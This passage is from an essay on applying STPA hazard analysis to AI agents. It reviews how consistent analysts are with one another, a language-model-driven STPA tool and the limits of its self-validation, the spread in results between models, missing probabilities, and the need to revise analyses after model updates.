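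The direct way to measure agreement is to give several teams the same system and count the findings they share. Thomas and Van Houdt mention one such test, in which INTA (presumably the Spanish aerospace institute) and others gave the Rolls-Royce engine control system to practitioners with standard STPA training. The practitioners consistently found the known flaws, but Thomas and Van Houdt give neither the number of practitioners nor a rate of agreement. Finding the same known flaws is also easier than producing the same full list of findings. The Stuttgart experiment cannot measure agreement between teams, because only one group used each method on each system.

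Thomas and Van Houdt recommend that every STPA team include an expert facilitator, which typically takes years of experience on large projects. An expert should make results more consistent, but also makes it harder to separate the method's contribution from the expert's. A small company with a few AI agents may not have access to such a person.

### Language models as analysts

Such a company might ask a language model to do the analysis. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool to do this. The model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. For each command that a controller can give, an ordinary program then creates four slots, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill every slot with an unsafe command or a reason why that type does not apply. Other programs check for problems such as vague constraints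 and unverified safety standards. If they find errors, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

Tetteh and colleagues call the tool self-validating because they ran STPA on the tool itself and derived 29 rules. Two strong models later analysed the tool, and a keyword search found 26 of the 29 rules reflected in their output. But the models' instructions already contained the rules, so this is weak evidence that the models derived them independently.

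In another test, the researchers wrote 20 requests meant to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations or overconfident conclusions. The 21 rules about the content of an analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Since these rules prohibit many of these mistakes, the test mainly shows that the model followed the rules.

Neither test shows whether the tool finds the right hazards. Five models analysed an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system under the same instructions, and their averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. The program creates four slots for every command, so the differences must come from how many commands each model put in the control structure and how many slots it marked as not applicable. A longer list may be more thorough or may only divide the same commands more finely.

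The slots also do not guarantee a complete analysis. If the model omits a developer who can edit a configuration file, the program creates no slots for that person and reports no gap. Because each slot holds one controller's command, the tool also misses unsafe combinations of commands from different controllers, just as a single-controller context table does.

No safety engineers have scored the tool's output, and Tetteh and colleagues regard this as the most important missing check. They advise having a qualified reviewer look for failures specific to the field and for misjudged severity. They also want the reviewer to compare the control structure with the system's real permissions and look closely at slots marked "not applicable". When eight of one model's answers were incomplete, the tool marked them "not applicable", although nobody had established that the commands were safe.

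### Completeness and probabilities

An analyst cannot prove that a list of hazards is complete, and Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, that guarantees this. Following an STPA with a second method therefore seems sensible where a missed hazard would have severe consequences. The Stuttgart results give this some support, because the methods covered different shares of the types.

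STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so it gives little help to a company that must choose which ten of a hundred constraints it has time for. The researchers who analysed the coding agent chose not to rank their hazards. They argue that likelihoods require incident records from inside a company, and that figures based on public documents would look more precise than they are. There are no past cases of catastrophic loss of control to count. One specialist in the regulators' trial similarly argued that a number for human performance leaves out the context in which a person acts.

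These good reasons not to invent numbers apply less to everyday clashes between agents, because a company can run its agents on a test cluster and count how often a particular unsafe combination occurs, much as Ma and colleagues counted payments over a shared limit. The measured rates hold only for the tasks and models tested, so a severe loss isn't acceptable just because the combination that leads to it was rare in testing.

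### When the agents change after the analysis

A hazard analysis of an AI agent could be out of date soon after it is finished, because the agent can get a new model overnight, whereas an aircraft's brake controller rarely changes. Even the same model can be unpredictable, because a small change in its input can cause a large change in its output, as Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*.

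Much of an STPA does not depend on predicting the model's behavior, however. The repair agent's permissions stay the same when its model changes, and so do the unsafe combinations that follow from them. A gateway that refuses changes during a freeze also works as before. The loss scenarios are more likely to become outdated, because the causes of an unsafe command may differ with a new model. The analyst should review these scenarios after every change of model, and also redo the control structure if the agent gains new tools or the ability to start helpers.

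A language model could make such reviews cheaper. The experiments by Tetteh and colleagues cost only tens of dollars in total, and their tool can compare an old analysis with a new one. But when Claude Sonnet 4 analysed the same system three times, it listed an average of 253 unsafe control actions with a standard deviation of about 17, so an engineer who sees ten new entries after an update can't be sure that the update caused them. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 every time, which makes changes easier to spot but doesn't mean that the list is right.

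Somebody also has to read the results. At two minutes per entry, reading a list of 253 takes more than eight hours, and a company that changes its agents every week would have to spend that time every week.
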